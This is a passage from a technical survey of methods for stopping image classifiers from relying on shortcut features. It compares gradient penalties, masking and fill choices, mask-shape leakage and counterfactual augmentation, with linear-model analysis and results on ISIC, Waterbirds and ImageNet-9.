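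*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) addresses the flat-slope problem by applying the gradient penalty to the largest masked gradient found within a distance $\epsilon$ of the training point, changing only masked features. If that gradient is at most $\delta$, then by the mean value theorem the output can change by at most $\delta\epsilon$ within that distance. The paper's own bound is looser, and its derivation assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivatives, which is false in general. For $f(s)=3s^2-2s^3$ at $s=0$, a radius of 0.1 is enough to find a slope of magnitude 0.66, whereas the ordinary penalty is zero. For the two-unit function, the radius has to exceed 0.25.

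Random sampling, gradient search and interval bounds are three ways to estimate the largest gradient near a training point. Sampling and search can miss it, while interval bounds overestimate it. As printed, all three formulas measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training point and leave out the size of the gradient. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so it would receive no penalty even if it relied on the shortcut. An implementation must therefore also penalize the gradient itself.

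Their results suggest that it helps to consider the gradient around each training point, but don't show that any one way of doing so is best. On their version of Decoy-MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with the ordinary gradient penalty and 94.7% with interval bounds on the gradient. On ISIC, the figures were 63.0% and 71.5%, and random sampling, the crudest of the three estimates, reached 78.2%.

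### When the region holds many copies of the shortcut

A marked region usually contains many pixels, and each may carry the same information. Heo and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that Avg-Ex can then leave most of the weight on the shortcut. Suppose $D$ shortcut features all equal the label $y$, and one core feature equals $y$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each shortcut feature. The fitted linear model gives each shortcut feature weight $1/(D+K)$ and the core feature weight $K/(D+K)$. Together, the shortcut features get $D/(D+K)$, which is 0.975 for $D=390$ and $K=10$.

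The model relies much more on the copies of the shortcut than on the core feature because averaging the copies cancels most of their noise. One copy has noise variance 1, but the mean of 390 copies has variance $1/390$, far below the core feature's $1/10$.

A squared-gradient penalty has exactly the same weakness. Let $w_d$ be the weight on copy $d$, $B$ the sum of those weights and $a$ the core weight. For labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the expected loss with independent noise of variance $\lambda$ is

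$$(1-a-B)^2+\frac{a^2}{K}+\lambda\sum_{d=1}^{D}w_d^2 .$$

The last term is also what a gradient penalty of strength $\lambda$ adds. Spreading $B$ evenly over the copies reduces that term to $\lambda B^2/D$, so with 390 copies the penalty for the same reliance on the shortcut is 390 times smaller. The weights in this version sum to slightly less than 1, but their ratio is the same as in the proposition. Using both the noise and the penalty at strength 1 only doubles $\lambda$, which reduces the shortcut's share of the total weight from 97.5% to 95.1%. Reducing that share to 50% requires $\lambda=39$.

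Using one random value for all the copies, like the shared offset in the previous section, avoids the problem because the last term becomes $\lambda B^2$. Replacing the whole region with the region from another randomly chosen example also works. If every training example gets such a replacement and the two labels are equally common, the copies carry no information about the label, so their best weight is zero.

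| Copies of the shortcut | Share of weight, independent noise or gradient penalty | Share of weight, shared noise | Share of weight, whole region replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 390 | 97.5% | 9.1% | 0% |

(These figures assume $K=10$ and a noise variance or penalty strength of 1.)

Heo and colleagues present the proposition as a drawback of robust training in general, but it covers only average noise. Worst-case perturbation behaves differently in a linear model. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that when each input can move by up to $\kappa$, the worst squared error for an example is

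$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\kappa\sum_d|w_d|\big)^2 .$$

If only masked features can move, the sum covers only the absolute values of their weights. Dividing a positive total weight among 390 copies of the shortcut therefore leaves the sum unchanged. With $K=10$, the solution gives the shortcut a weight of exactly zero once $\kappa$ reaches about 0.38, whether there is one copy or 390. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves the copies with 97.5% of the weight.

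The advantage depends on letting every pixel move by $\kappa$ at once. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_d w_d^2}$, and dilution returns. The method of Ghitu and colleagues also measures the Euclidean length of the gradient. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so searching around the training point doesn't help, and 390 copies make the penalty about 20 times smaller.

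This weakens one of Heo and colleagues' explanations for their results. Their best models combined PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty, and the gains were largest on their version of Decoy-MNIST, where half of each image is the shortcut. They attribute this to the difficulty that Proposition 1 describes. But in the proposition's setting, the same dilution affects both noise and a gradient penalty, and it doesn't affect exact worst-case training. The proposition therefore doesn't justify adding the penalty.

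The gradient measurements are more informative. The median size of the gradient on the decoy half of the image was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex. Its size relative to the gradient on the digit half was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with IBP-Ex. The penalty had apparently reduced the model's sensitivity to the whole image, including the digit. IBP-Ex made the model much more sensitive to the digit than to the decoy, but left it quite sensitive to the decoy. Combining the two methods made both the decoy gradient and its relative size small.

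A plausible explanation is that the penalty flattens the function near each training image, which makes the worst perturbation easier to find and the interval bounds tighter, while robust training extends the flat area. Heo and colleagues did not test this directly, but it fits one of their parameter checks, which varied only the PGD radius and kept the penalty strength at 1. Accuracy on the worst digit was 30.0% at a radius of 0.1 and 91.3% at a radius of 1.

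### What replacement changes that a slope penalty doesn't

Replacing inputs also has an equivalent penalty in linear regression, but it isn't a penalty on slopes. Liu, Najmi and Sundararajan (2020), in *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation*, analyze training in which each feature is replaced by its average over the dataset, independently and with probability $p$. Call a feature's weight times its value, $\beta_jx_j$, its contribution. With enough augmented data, the fitted model minimizes the ordinary squared error over the $n$ original examples plus $p$ times

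$$n\Big(\sum_j\mathrm{var}(\beta_jx_j)-\mathrm{var}(\hat y)\Big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction. The result holds for any $p$ below 1 and does not require small changes. The term is zero if the features are uncorrelated, positive if their contributions tend to cancel, and negative if they reinforce each other. The details of the replacement matter a great deal. If the fill value is zero and the surviving features are scaled up to compensate, the penalty becomes a weighted sum of squared weights, much closer to a gradient penalty.

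For deep networks, Liu and colleagues have only an empirical counterpart. In networks with up to ten hidden layers, they replaced contributions with attributions and found that the corresponding quantity fell as they erased more inputs. This doesn't establish that the two training procedures are equivalent.

Random erasure without a mask works poorly against a shortcut, because the penalty shifts weight toward features that agree with each other. In the two-feature model, erasing each feature half the time gives the core feature a weight of 0.5 and the shortcut 0.75. The model then classifies only 16% of examples correctly when the shortcut is reversed. With the 390 copies above, the core weight is 0.004 and the copies' total weight is 1.99, because the copies that aren't erased still reveal the label.

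With a mask, the developer can replace only the shortcut. In the two-feature model, let $a$ be the core weight and $b$ the shortcut weight, and give each example the shortcut value of a random other example with probability $p$. If the labels are balanced, the expected loss rises by

$$2p\,b\,(1-a).$$

The penalty for using the shortcut now depends on how much of the label the core feature leaves unexplained, whereas a gradient penalty adds $\lambda b^2$ regardless of $a$. At $p=0.5$ the weights $a$ and $b$ are 0.75 and 0.125. At $p=1$ they are 0.8 and 0, the weights of the best model that uses only the core feature. The gradient penalty approaches that solution only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

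The two methods also differ from the first training step. If both weights start at zero, ERM initially increases them at the same rate. The gradient penalty has no effect yet, because the derivative of $\lambda b^2$ is zero at $b=0$. Replacement reduces the shortcut weight's initial rate of increase by a fraction $p$. The order in which features are learned doesn't affect the final solution in a linear model, but it can in a deep network, because the loss gradient becomes small once the network fits the training examples and little more is learned.

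*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) studies this effect in a two-layer convolutional network. Each synthetic image contains strong noise and one of several useful features, some much rarer than others. Without augmentation, the network learns the common feature, then memorizes the noise in the remaining training images. It reaches perfect training accuracy without learning the rare features, and it misclassifies about half of the new images that contain them. With augmentation that makes all the features equally common, it learns them before it can memorize the noise. The theorems assume far more dimensions than examples. They describe the network when it first fits all the training data, so longer training could change the result.

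They extend the argument to shortcuts, but without a formal proof. Early in training, the weight on a shortcut grows in proportion to the difference between its frequencies in the two classes. In ISIC, patches appear in 46.5% of the benign images, so pasting them into the same share of the malignant images would make that difference zero before training starts.

An experiment on photographs of cats and dogs shows that augmentation can help even when the shortcut remains predictive. Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixels to the upper half of some cat images and the lower half of some dog images. They then shifted only that row, by a random amount of up to two pixels in each pass through the data. In two of the three layouts, the row's position still separated the classes perfectly after the shifts, but accuracy on test images without the row improved. Shifting the row seems to have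 made it harder to learn, so that the network relied more on the animals. Random cropping often helped more, but it also shifts the animals, so its benefit is weaker evidence about the shortcut.

Later theory extends the argument to erasing and swapping parts of images. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) shows that a two-layer network learns rarer features with Cutout, which removes random patches, than without it, and still rarer ones with CutMix, which swaps patches between images and mixes their labels. The paper's data contain no shortcut, and neither method uses a mask. Because CutMix leads the network to learn all features about equally, however rare, the network would presumably also learn a shortcut that predicts the label.

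## Masking the region out, and the traces it leaves

If the developer knows where the shortcut is, the most direct fix is to erase that region, but a classifier can also learn from whatever replaces it.

### Erasing in training, at use, or inside the network

A developer can mask only the training images. The deployed model then runs on unmasked images and takes no more compute than an ERM model. But training never shows the model real content in the region, so it doesn't teach the model to ignore that content. In the two-feature model, setting $s=0$ in every training example reduces the output to $ac$, and the loss no longer depends on the shortcut weight $b$. Training finds $a=0.8$, the best weight for the core feature alone, and leaves $b$ at its starting value. This is harmless if $b$ started at zero. But if the developer is fine-tuning a model that already relied on the shortcut, with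 $b=1$, and the shortcut is reversed at deployment, the model gets only about 31% of examples right. Weight decay would shrink $b$, and replacing the shortcut with values from random other examples would drive $b$ to zero.

Masking images at deployment as well as in training gives the model the same kind of input in both settings. But every new image then needs a mask, usually from a segmentation model (a network that labels each pixel), and that model's mistakes carry over to the classifier. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, decided against this approach because it needs reliable segmentation at deployment and adds computation to every prediction.

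The third procedure, late masking, passes the full image through the earlier layers and then sets the features at the marked locations to zero. Early masking is applied to the image itself. Late masking also needs a mask for every new image.

*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) compared these procedures on bird photographs, where the background is the shortcut and the mask covers everything except the bird. The models were trained on 5,994 images of 200 species from the CUB dataset and tested on Waterbirds, which puts the CUB birds on different backgrounds. A segmentation model supplied the masks, and the masked background was replaced with black. The first comparison kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only the final classification layer. The networks included ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and a vision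 transformer (ViT), which divides the image into square patches, called tokens, and lets every token exchange information with the others.

| Masked in training | Masked at test | ConvNeXt-B, accuracy on Waterbirds | ViT-B, accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Yes | No | 67.2% | 82.2% |
| No | Yes | 68.5% | 83.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 80.1% | 86.9% |

Masking only in training or only at test time hardly helped ConvNeXt, while masking at both stages added 14 points. The ViT got about half of its gain from masking in training alone. A developer who can't run a segmentation model at deployment can therefore expect a smaller benefit, and perhaps almost none with a convolutional network.

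Early masking also beat late masking. These are the Waterbirds results after training all layers:

| Network | No masking | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

Late masking can leave traces of the background because earlier layers may already have mixed it into the features at the bird's location. Suppose one layer computes $z_1=x_1+wx_2$ at that location, where $x_1$ is the image content at the bird and $x_2$ is the content of the background. Early masking sets $x_2$ to zero, which leaves $z_1=x_1$. Late masking removes the features at the background's location but leaves $wx_2$ in $z_1$. If the background predicts the label in training, training can increase $w$. The more layers come before the mask, the more background can reach the bird's location. In the smallest ConvNeXt, accuracy was 77.2% with the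 mask after the last stage, 81.2% with the mask one stage earlier, and about 88% with the mask on the image. The largest ConvNeXt gained almost nothing from moving the mask one stage earlier, so only masking the image worked well at every size.

Cropping also changes the input, but it leaves no hole. *A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) selects crops without human masks. It uses a small self-supervised ViT (one trained without labels) to find the two non-overlapping squares, one 64 pixels a side and the other 32, that receive the most attention. A much larger ViT then turns each crop into features for a simple classifier. The small model selects the crops because, unexpectedly, small self-supervised ViTs concentrate their attention on the main object better than large ones do. In one family, the smallest model put 76.7% of its attention inside the boxes that annotators had drawn around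 the birds in Waterbirds, compared with 57.7% for a model about 320 times larger.

With the same large ViT, switching from full images to crops raised worst-group accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% on a hard dog-breed benchmark and from 92.8% to 95.3% on Waterbirds. But on an eight-class animal dataset, worst-class accuracy fell from 75.9% to 70.8%, and on a cat-and-dog dataset the crops made almost no difference. Cropping also discards useful evidence when it misses part of the animal. The method relies on the most conspicuous object being the core feature, which is doubtful for ISIC, where a large colored patch may be more conspicuous than a small mole.

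### What to put in the hole

Convolutional networks need a value at every pixel, so erasing a region means overwriting it. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), researchers have not agreed on the best way to do this. The textbook favors inpainting and blurring and warns that overwriting pixels with a fixed value may not remove information.

| Fill | What goes into the region | Trace |
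|---|---|---|
| Constant | One color for all images, often black or gray | A flat area with a sharp edge |
| Mean | The average color of the dataset or of the image | A flat area, usually with a softer edge |
| Blur | A smoothed copy of the original content | Missing fine detail, plus the coarse content itself |
| Pixel shuffle | Random pixels from the rest of the image | Natural colors without any spatial structure |
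| Noise | Random values | Far more variation between neighboring pixels than a photograph has |
| Inpainting | Content that a generative model predicts from the surroundings | The generator's own texture, and sometimes an invented object |

Blurring is a poor way to hide a patch of uniform color, because it removes little except the outline. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) could still roughly tell what was in photographs after blurring them completely. Shuffling the patch's own pixels would also leave its color in place, so the replacement pixels have to come from elsewhere in the image.

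A flat fill is very easy to detect. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network with only three convolutional layers to mark which pixels of an image had been filled in, and it made almost no errors when the fill value was fixed. They then designed a fill that is harder to detect, which replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with weight 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbors and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbors are also missing, the averages form a system of linear equations, which they solve jointly. They also add a little random noise to hide the exact linear relationship. The detector made many more errors on these images.

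That test removed randomly chosen pixels, most of which still had intact neighbors. In a wide hole the same equations produce a smooth surface, because an average can't be brighter than the brightest pixel on the border or darker than the darkest. Apart from the added noise, the hole would have no texture, so a network could probably detect the hole on skin with hairs and pores. Inpainting is the better candidate for large regions. But the generator works from the surroundings, so if part of the erased object remains at the edge, the generator may draw the object again.

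### When only one class has holes

In ISIC, only benign images have colored patches. If a developer overwrites every patch with the same gray, 8,973 benign images will have a gray hole and no malignant image will. Among the images without a hole, 19.5% are malignant. The hole therefore predicts the label as well as the patch did, and a model trained with ERM can learn to use it in the same way.

The effect in a clinic depends on whether its software also fills in patches. If it does, a malignant lesion photographed beside a patch reaches the model with a gray hole next to it, and the model is likely to classify it as benign. If it doesn't, the model receives a colored object that was absent from its training images, and its response is hard to predict. Testing on held-out ISIC images with the same gray fill would reveal neither problem, because only benign images have holes in that set, as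 in the training set.

The remedy is to cut similar holes in the same share of images in every class. In ISIC, the developer should cut holes in 1,165 malignant images to match the share among benign images, using masks borrowed from benign images and the same fill. Images with and without holes are then equally likely to be malignant (11.5%). The holes should also match in size and position across the two classes. This takes care, because a borrowed mask may cover part of a malignant lesion. If the developer discards those cases, and malignant lesions tend to be larger, the malignant images will have smaller holes and hole size will predict the label.

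When the shortcut can appear in only a few places, the developer can blank all of them in every image. For Decoy-MNIST, this means blanking all four corners. The blanked area is then identical in every image and carries no information about the digit, whatever fill is used.

Matching the holes also makes the quality of the fill matter less, which probably explains a result of Roder and Schweighofer. Their method, AutoBackSwap, cuts objects out of training images and pastes them onto the backgrounds of other images. The fill goes into the hole each object leaves in its old background, so it doesn't cover the shortcut. They compared a generative inpainting network with five simple fills. The network did best, but only by about 2 points of worst-group accuracy and 1 point of average accuracy. Average color, shuffled pixels and shuffled patches came close, and constant gray and noise did worst.

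AutoBackSwap pairs each background with objects of every class, so a badly filled hole appears about equally often with each label, and detecting it doesn't help a classifier predict the label. The small difference between fills therefore doesn't show that filling holes with gray is safe when only one class has them.

### What the shape of a mask reveals

Even if every image has a hole, the hole's shape or position can reveal the label. Rong and colleagues describe a task in which the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. Masking the object removes all its pixels, but the position of the hole still shows which side it was on.

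They express the general problem as an identity. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image, and let $I$ denote mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information the pixels add about the label once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the label, and the third is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known. With a gray fill, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the classifier receives all the information the mask contains about the label. If nobody can detect the fill, the third term nearly cancels the second.

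In the ISIC case, the uncertainty about the label is 0.515 bits, and knowing whether an image has a hole removes $I(C;M) = 0.095$ bits of it, nearly a fifth. With gray fill, all 0.095 bits remain available from the image. Matching the holes across classes reduces $I(C;M)$ to zero, whatever the fill.

A mask's shape alone can leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on black-and-white masks of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without any of the image content. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. These masks marked the pixels that attribution methods had ranked as most important, so they tended to follow the object. A rectangle around a colored patch would reveal much less, but the result shows that masks can't be assumed to be neutral.

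Mask shape complicates the reading of a well-known skin-lesion experiment. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, trained and tested networks on images from which they had removed the lesion. They first blacked out the lesion along its outline, then covered it with a black rectangle to hide the border, and finally enlarged the rectangle to at least 250×250 pixels in a 299×299 image. The last version hides about 70% of a typical image and is meant to conceal the lesion's size as well. The networks still scored above an AUC of 67%, which 157 dermatologists had achieved on a separate set of intact images. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is chance.)

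Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks used spurious cues in the remaining skin and in artifacts such as rulers and ink. That is probably true, but the masks also leaked information about the diagnosis. Lesions too big for the 250-pixel square were covered by larger rectangles, so the largest masks still marked the largest lesions, and melanomas tend to be large. The first version, a black silhouette, leaks even more because it shows the lesion's shape, which is part of the core feature. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, used masks that preserve this shape because it matters in diagnosis.

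In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on 93,203 chest X-rays, using both exact lung outlines and rectangular boxes. When they removed everything inside the box in both training and testing, the AUC for pneumonia was still at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. Networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. Some of the evidence outside an exact outline is legitimate, because fluid around the lungs can lie beyond it. The boxes also still show roughly how large the lungs are.

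The same procedure gave a very different result on photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. With the disc masked, the AUC was 0.58 for an exact outline and 0.44 for a box, so masking does not always leave enough information to predict the label. The masked X-rays still contained a lot of that information, so a developer who masks one known shortcut in similar X-rays may well leave others in place, which the model can use instead of the core feature.

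### Blanks the model never saw

A blank region can also cause errors when it is unrelated to the label. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. They removed 16×16-pixel squares from photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, and recorded how the predictions changed. A standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", apparently because the pattern of black squares resembled these objects. Once they had removed a quarter of the image, most of its predictions were unrelated to what remained. Its predictions changed quickly even when the squares came from unimportant parts of the picture. Filling the squares with mean or random colors gave similar results, and blurring them reduced the effect without eliminating it.

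Aniraj and colleagues' results help separate the effect of unfamiliar blanks from the loss of useful background. When they blacked out the backgrounds of CUB test images, the accuracy of a ConvNeXt that had never seen blanks fell from 88.0% to 77.5%. A ConvNeXt trained on blacked-out backgrounds scored 85.7% on the same blacked-out images, so about 8 of the 10.5 lost points came from the unfamiliar blanks. The ViT lost only 1.5 points in the same test.

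When a test fills in a shortcut and measures the drop in accuracy, the fill itself may cause some of the drop. This may have happened in Heo and colleagues' test on benign ISIC images with mean-filled patches, because the models had never seen such regions in training.

After Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet with a random half of the squares removed from each training image, removing more squares changed its predictions much less often than before. Because the random blanks appear in every class, this retraining also avoids creating a new shortcut.

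With a ViT, the tokens that cover the region can be dropped instead, so no fill is needed. This largely prevented missingness bias without retraining and worked better than blacking out the same squares. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but ViTs classify correctly after the tokens are dropped. But dropping tokens doesn't hide the mask's shape, because the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings and the network can in principle infer which positions are missing. If only benign images lose tokens in training, the gap can become a shortcut, just as a gray hole can.

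### Masks that are too tight or too wide

Real masks have errors, and their effect depends on whether the mask is too tight or too wide around the object. Roder and Schweighofer tested this on Waterbirds by varying the labels that teach AutoBackSwap to find the bird. They divided each of 287 images into a 16×16 grid and compared three rules for labeling a square as bird. The tight rule required every pixel in the square to belong to the bird, the standard rule required a quarter of them, and the wide rule required only one pixel. Compared with the standard rule, the wide rule reduced worst-group accuracy only slightly. The tight rule reduced worst-group accuracy steeply and average accuracy less.

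Under the tight rule, the region to be ignored cuts into the bird, so the cut-out bird may lose its beak, feet or wing tips, which help to identify it. Any missing pieces stay in the old background, where the method then pastes birds of other classes. A wide outline keeps the whole bird but also a narrow rim of its old surroundings. For this reason, AutoBackSwap uses a tighter outline to cut out the bird and a wider one to clear it from the background.

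A thin rim of water left around a bird is weak evidence of the habitat, but a thin rim of bright color left around a filled patch could identify the patch almost as well as the whole patch did. The mask should therefore extend a little past the patch, as Nauta and colleagues' widened ISIC masks do, but stop before the lesion.

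## Counterfactual augmentation compared with explanation penalties

Counterfactual augmentation adds training examples in which the shortcut is visible but points to the wrong label. Masking hides the shortcut, so the model never trains on such examples. In ISIC, a developer could keep every original image and add 2,178 copies of malignant images with patches pasted in. Malignant lesions would then be equally common among images with and without a patch.

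### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

Pasting a patch beside a malignant lesion changes the shortcut but keeps the label. For an image $x$ with label $y$, call the edited copy $x^{s}$ and let $p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to $y$. The copy adds ordinary cross-entropy with the original label:

$$-\log p_y(x^{s}).$$

An edit can also change the core feature and leave the shortcut alone. If it puts in the core feature of another class, the copy takes that class's label and again adds ordinary cross-entropy. If it only removes the core feature, no class fits the copy. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, label such copies "not $y$". Writing $x^{0}$ for the image without its core feature, the loss is

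$$-\log\big(1-p_y(x^{0})\big).$$

Their full loss adds these two terms to the cross-entropy on the original image. They also tried two other training targets for the copies. Equal probabilities for all classes did little to remove the shortcut, and equal probabilities for all classes except $y$ worked less well than "not $y$".

With two classes, "not $y$" means the other class. Cutting the lesion out of a benign ISIC image can leave a patch on bare skin, and the loss then trains the model to call that image malignant. That diagnosis is wrong, but training on it counters the rule "patch means benign".

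The correction is weaker with more classes. If a model were given only the background, its combined loss on an original and its copy would be $-\log p-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the background's usual class. This loss is lowest at $p=0.5$. With two classes, the background would then carry no information, but with nine, the usual class would still get half of the probability and the other eight would share the rest.

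### Added copies in the two-feature model

In the two-feature model, suppose the developer adds copies in which $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and let $\rho$ be the average of $s$ times the label over the whole training set. The expected loss is

$$(1-a)^2+0.25\,a^2+b^2-2\rho\,b\,(1-a),$$

and its minimum is at

$$a=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1.25-\rho^2},\qquad b=\frac{0.25\,\rho}{1.25-\rho^2}.$$

Training only on the copies ($\rho=0$) gives $a=0.8$ and $b=0$, the same weights as replacing every shortcut value. Training on equal numbers of copies and confounded originals ($\rho=0.5$) gives $a=0.75$ and $b=0.125$, the same weights as replacing half of the values, so the model still partly relies on the shortcut. With Gaussian noise, this model is right 99.0% of the time when the shortcut agrees with the label and 95.2% when it is reversed.

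Other edits give different weights. Each row below except the first and last adds one copy per original.

| Training data | Core weight a | Shortcut weight b | Correct with the shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Copies with the shortcut set to zero | 0.667 | 0.333 | 84.1% |
| Copies with the core feature set to zero, target 0 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 93.3% |
| Copies with a random shortcut | 0.75 | 0.125 | 95.2% |
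| Copies with the shortcut reversed | 0.8 | 0 | 97.7% |
| Copies with the core feature and the label reversed | 0.8 | 0 | 97.7% |
| Random-shortcut copies, originals dropped | 0.8 | 0 | 97.7% |

Reversing the shortcut works better than randomizing it because half of the randomized copies keep the original value. But adding too many reversed copies would make the model use the shortcut backwards. For example, three per original would make $\rho=-0.5$ and $b=-0.125$.

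The copies without a core feature act like an explanation penalty. Their target is 0 and the model outputs $bs$, so each copy adds exactly $b^2$ to the loss, the same as a gradient penalty of strength 1. This may be why Chang and colleagues had little success with equal class probabilities, the classification counterpart of a zero target. One advantage of the copies over the penalty is that they keep their full strength when many pixels repeat the shortcut, as does noise shared by all the marked pixels.

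Dropping the originals is harmless in this model because the edits are perfect, but in practice they may not be. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) varied the share of edited data when training a robot controller for a simulated kitchen. On a task that differed from the training data, success increased as the edited share rose to 90%. With edited data alone, success fell and results varied widely between runs. The paper attributes the drop to selection bias in the synthetic data.

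### Edited images compared with a gradient penalty

Chang and colleagues tested both kinds of edit against a gradient penalty on three image datasets where the background is the shortcut. Their penalty averages the squared gradient of the correct class's score over the background pixels. The 2017 penalty on summed log-probabilities had performed poorly. They used a variant of ResNet-50 and ran each setting three times.

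To remove an object, they filled its region with gray, random noise, its own pixels shuffled, a tiled piece of the background, or content from a pretrained inpainting network. To change the background, they used noise, shuffled pixels, the background of an image from another class, or FGSM, a one-step attack that changes pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

Chang and colleagues' main test uses ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes with 5,045 training images each. One test set, Mixed-Rand, puts each object on a background from another class chosen at random. Another, Mixed-Next, always uses a background from the next class in the list. Chang and colleagues left background swapping out of this comparison because the test sets are themselves made by swapping backgrounds. When they removed an object, they removed the whole rectangle around it to hide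 its outline.

| Training | Original test images | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0 ± 0.7% | 51.5 ± 0.4% | 47.5 ± 0.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 82.5 ± 0.6% | 52.4 ± 2.4% | 48.5 ± 1.4% |
| Object removed by inpainting | 80.5 ± 0.6% | 53.3 ± 0.2% | 50.0 ± 0.4% |
| Background shuffled | 83.5 ± 0.0% | 57.1 ± 0.8% | 53.3 ± 0.7% |
| Background shuffled, plus penalty | 83.0 ± 0.7% | 57.1 ± 0.9% | 52.8 ± 1.6% |
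| Both edits | 81.2 ± 0.7% | 58.2 ± 1.7% | 54.2 ± 1.0% |
| Both edits, plus penalty | 81.9 ± 1.2% | 58.0 ± 1.2% | 55.5 ± 2.1% |

(The spreads are standard deviations over the three runs.)

On Mixed-Next, the penalty alone gained 1 point over ERM, while shuffling the backgrounds gained almost 6. Adding the penalty to shuffling brought no gain, and adding it to both edits raised the average by 1.3 points, which is within the spread. Chang and colleagues take the improvement from combining methods as a sign that the methods work in different ways. The results support this more strongly for the two edits than for the penalty. The penalty strength in the table, 0.0001, is the smallest they tried.

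Only part of the gain from shuffling comes from ignoring the background, since accuracy also rose on the original images, where the background helps. Chang and colleagues suggest that the extra copies provide more object images to learn from. They measured reliance on the background more directly by replacing each image's background with one from the next class and recording how much the probability of that class rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points for ERM, 9.9 with the penalty, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds, 7.4 with removed objects and 6.8 with all three corrections. By this measure, removing objects reduced reliance on the background more than shuffling backgrounds did, though it gave lower accuracy.

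The methods rank differently on the other two datasets. In their version of Waterbirds, 95% of training birds appear on their usual background, while every bird in the flipped test set appears on the opposite background. The Caltech Camera Traps dataset contains photographs of 15 classes of animals, including 13,553 training images, and its test images come from camera locations absent from training.

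| Training | Waterbirds, flipped backgrounds (accuracy) | Camera traps, new locations (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.1 ± 0.4% | 70.2 ± 1.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.6 ± 0.9% | 72.2 ± 1.1% |
| Object removed | 85.6 ± 0.3% | 70.4 ± 2.8% |
| Background changed | 80.7 ± 0.2% | 70.8 ± 1.9% |
| Both edits | 89.6 ± 0.7% | 72.3 ± 2.1% |
| Object removed, plus penalty | not reported | 74.0 ± 1.0% |
| Both edits, plus penalty | 90.6 ± 0.0% | 73.2 ± 1.1% |

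(For Waterbirds, the edits are inpainting and background noise. For the camera traps, they are tiling and shuffled pixels.)

On Waterbirds, removing the bird helped far more than the penalty did, but it also lowered accuracy on the usual backgrounds from 98.4% to 95.2%. Both changes fit the two-class analysis above, because the loss trains the model to label a water background without a bird as "landbird".

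Accuracy on flipped backgrounds depended heavily on what filled the bird's region. Noise and shuffled pixels reduced it to 73.2% and 71.7%, below ERM. A network that detects the fill can reverse its background rule only on the edited copies and keep the rule everywhere else. But gray is just as easy to detect, and it raised accuracy to 81.9%, with a spread of 4.9 points, so detectability can't fully explain the drop.

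The penalty compares best with the edits on the camera-trap images, where it scored higher than either edit in the table, though FGSM came close at 71.9%. Adding the penalty to object removal raised the average by 3.6 points. With three runs and these spreads, that gain is suggestive but not firm. Edits may be weaker here because the animals occupy small boxes, the training set is small, and nobody had tuned the inpainting network for such scenes. Poor fills don't affect the penalty because it doesn't use them.

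The penalty needs tuning. The strengths used in these results were 0.0001 on ImageNet-9, 10 on Waterbirds and 100 on the camera traps. At a strength of 100 on ImageNet-9, the model's attribution maps overlapped with the objects almost as well as after shuffling, but Mixed-Next accuracy was only 45.9%. At 1,000 on Waterbirds, the penalized model had the best overlap of the methods Chang and colleagues list, but its accuracy on flipped backgrounds was 72.4%. Both accuracies were below ERM's.

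### When masks are few or incomplete

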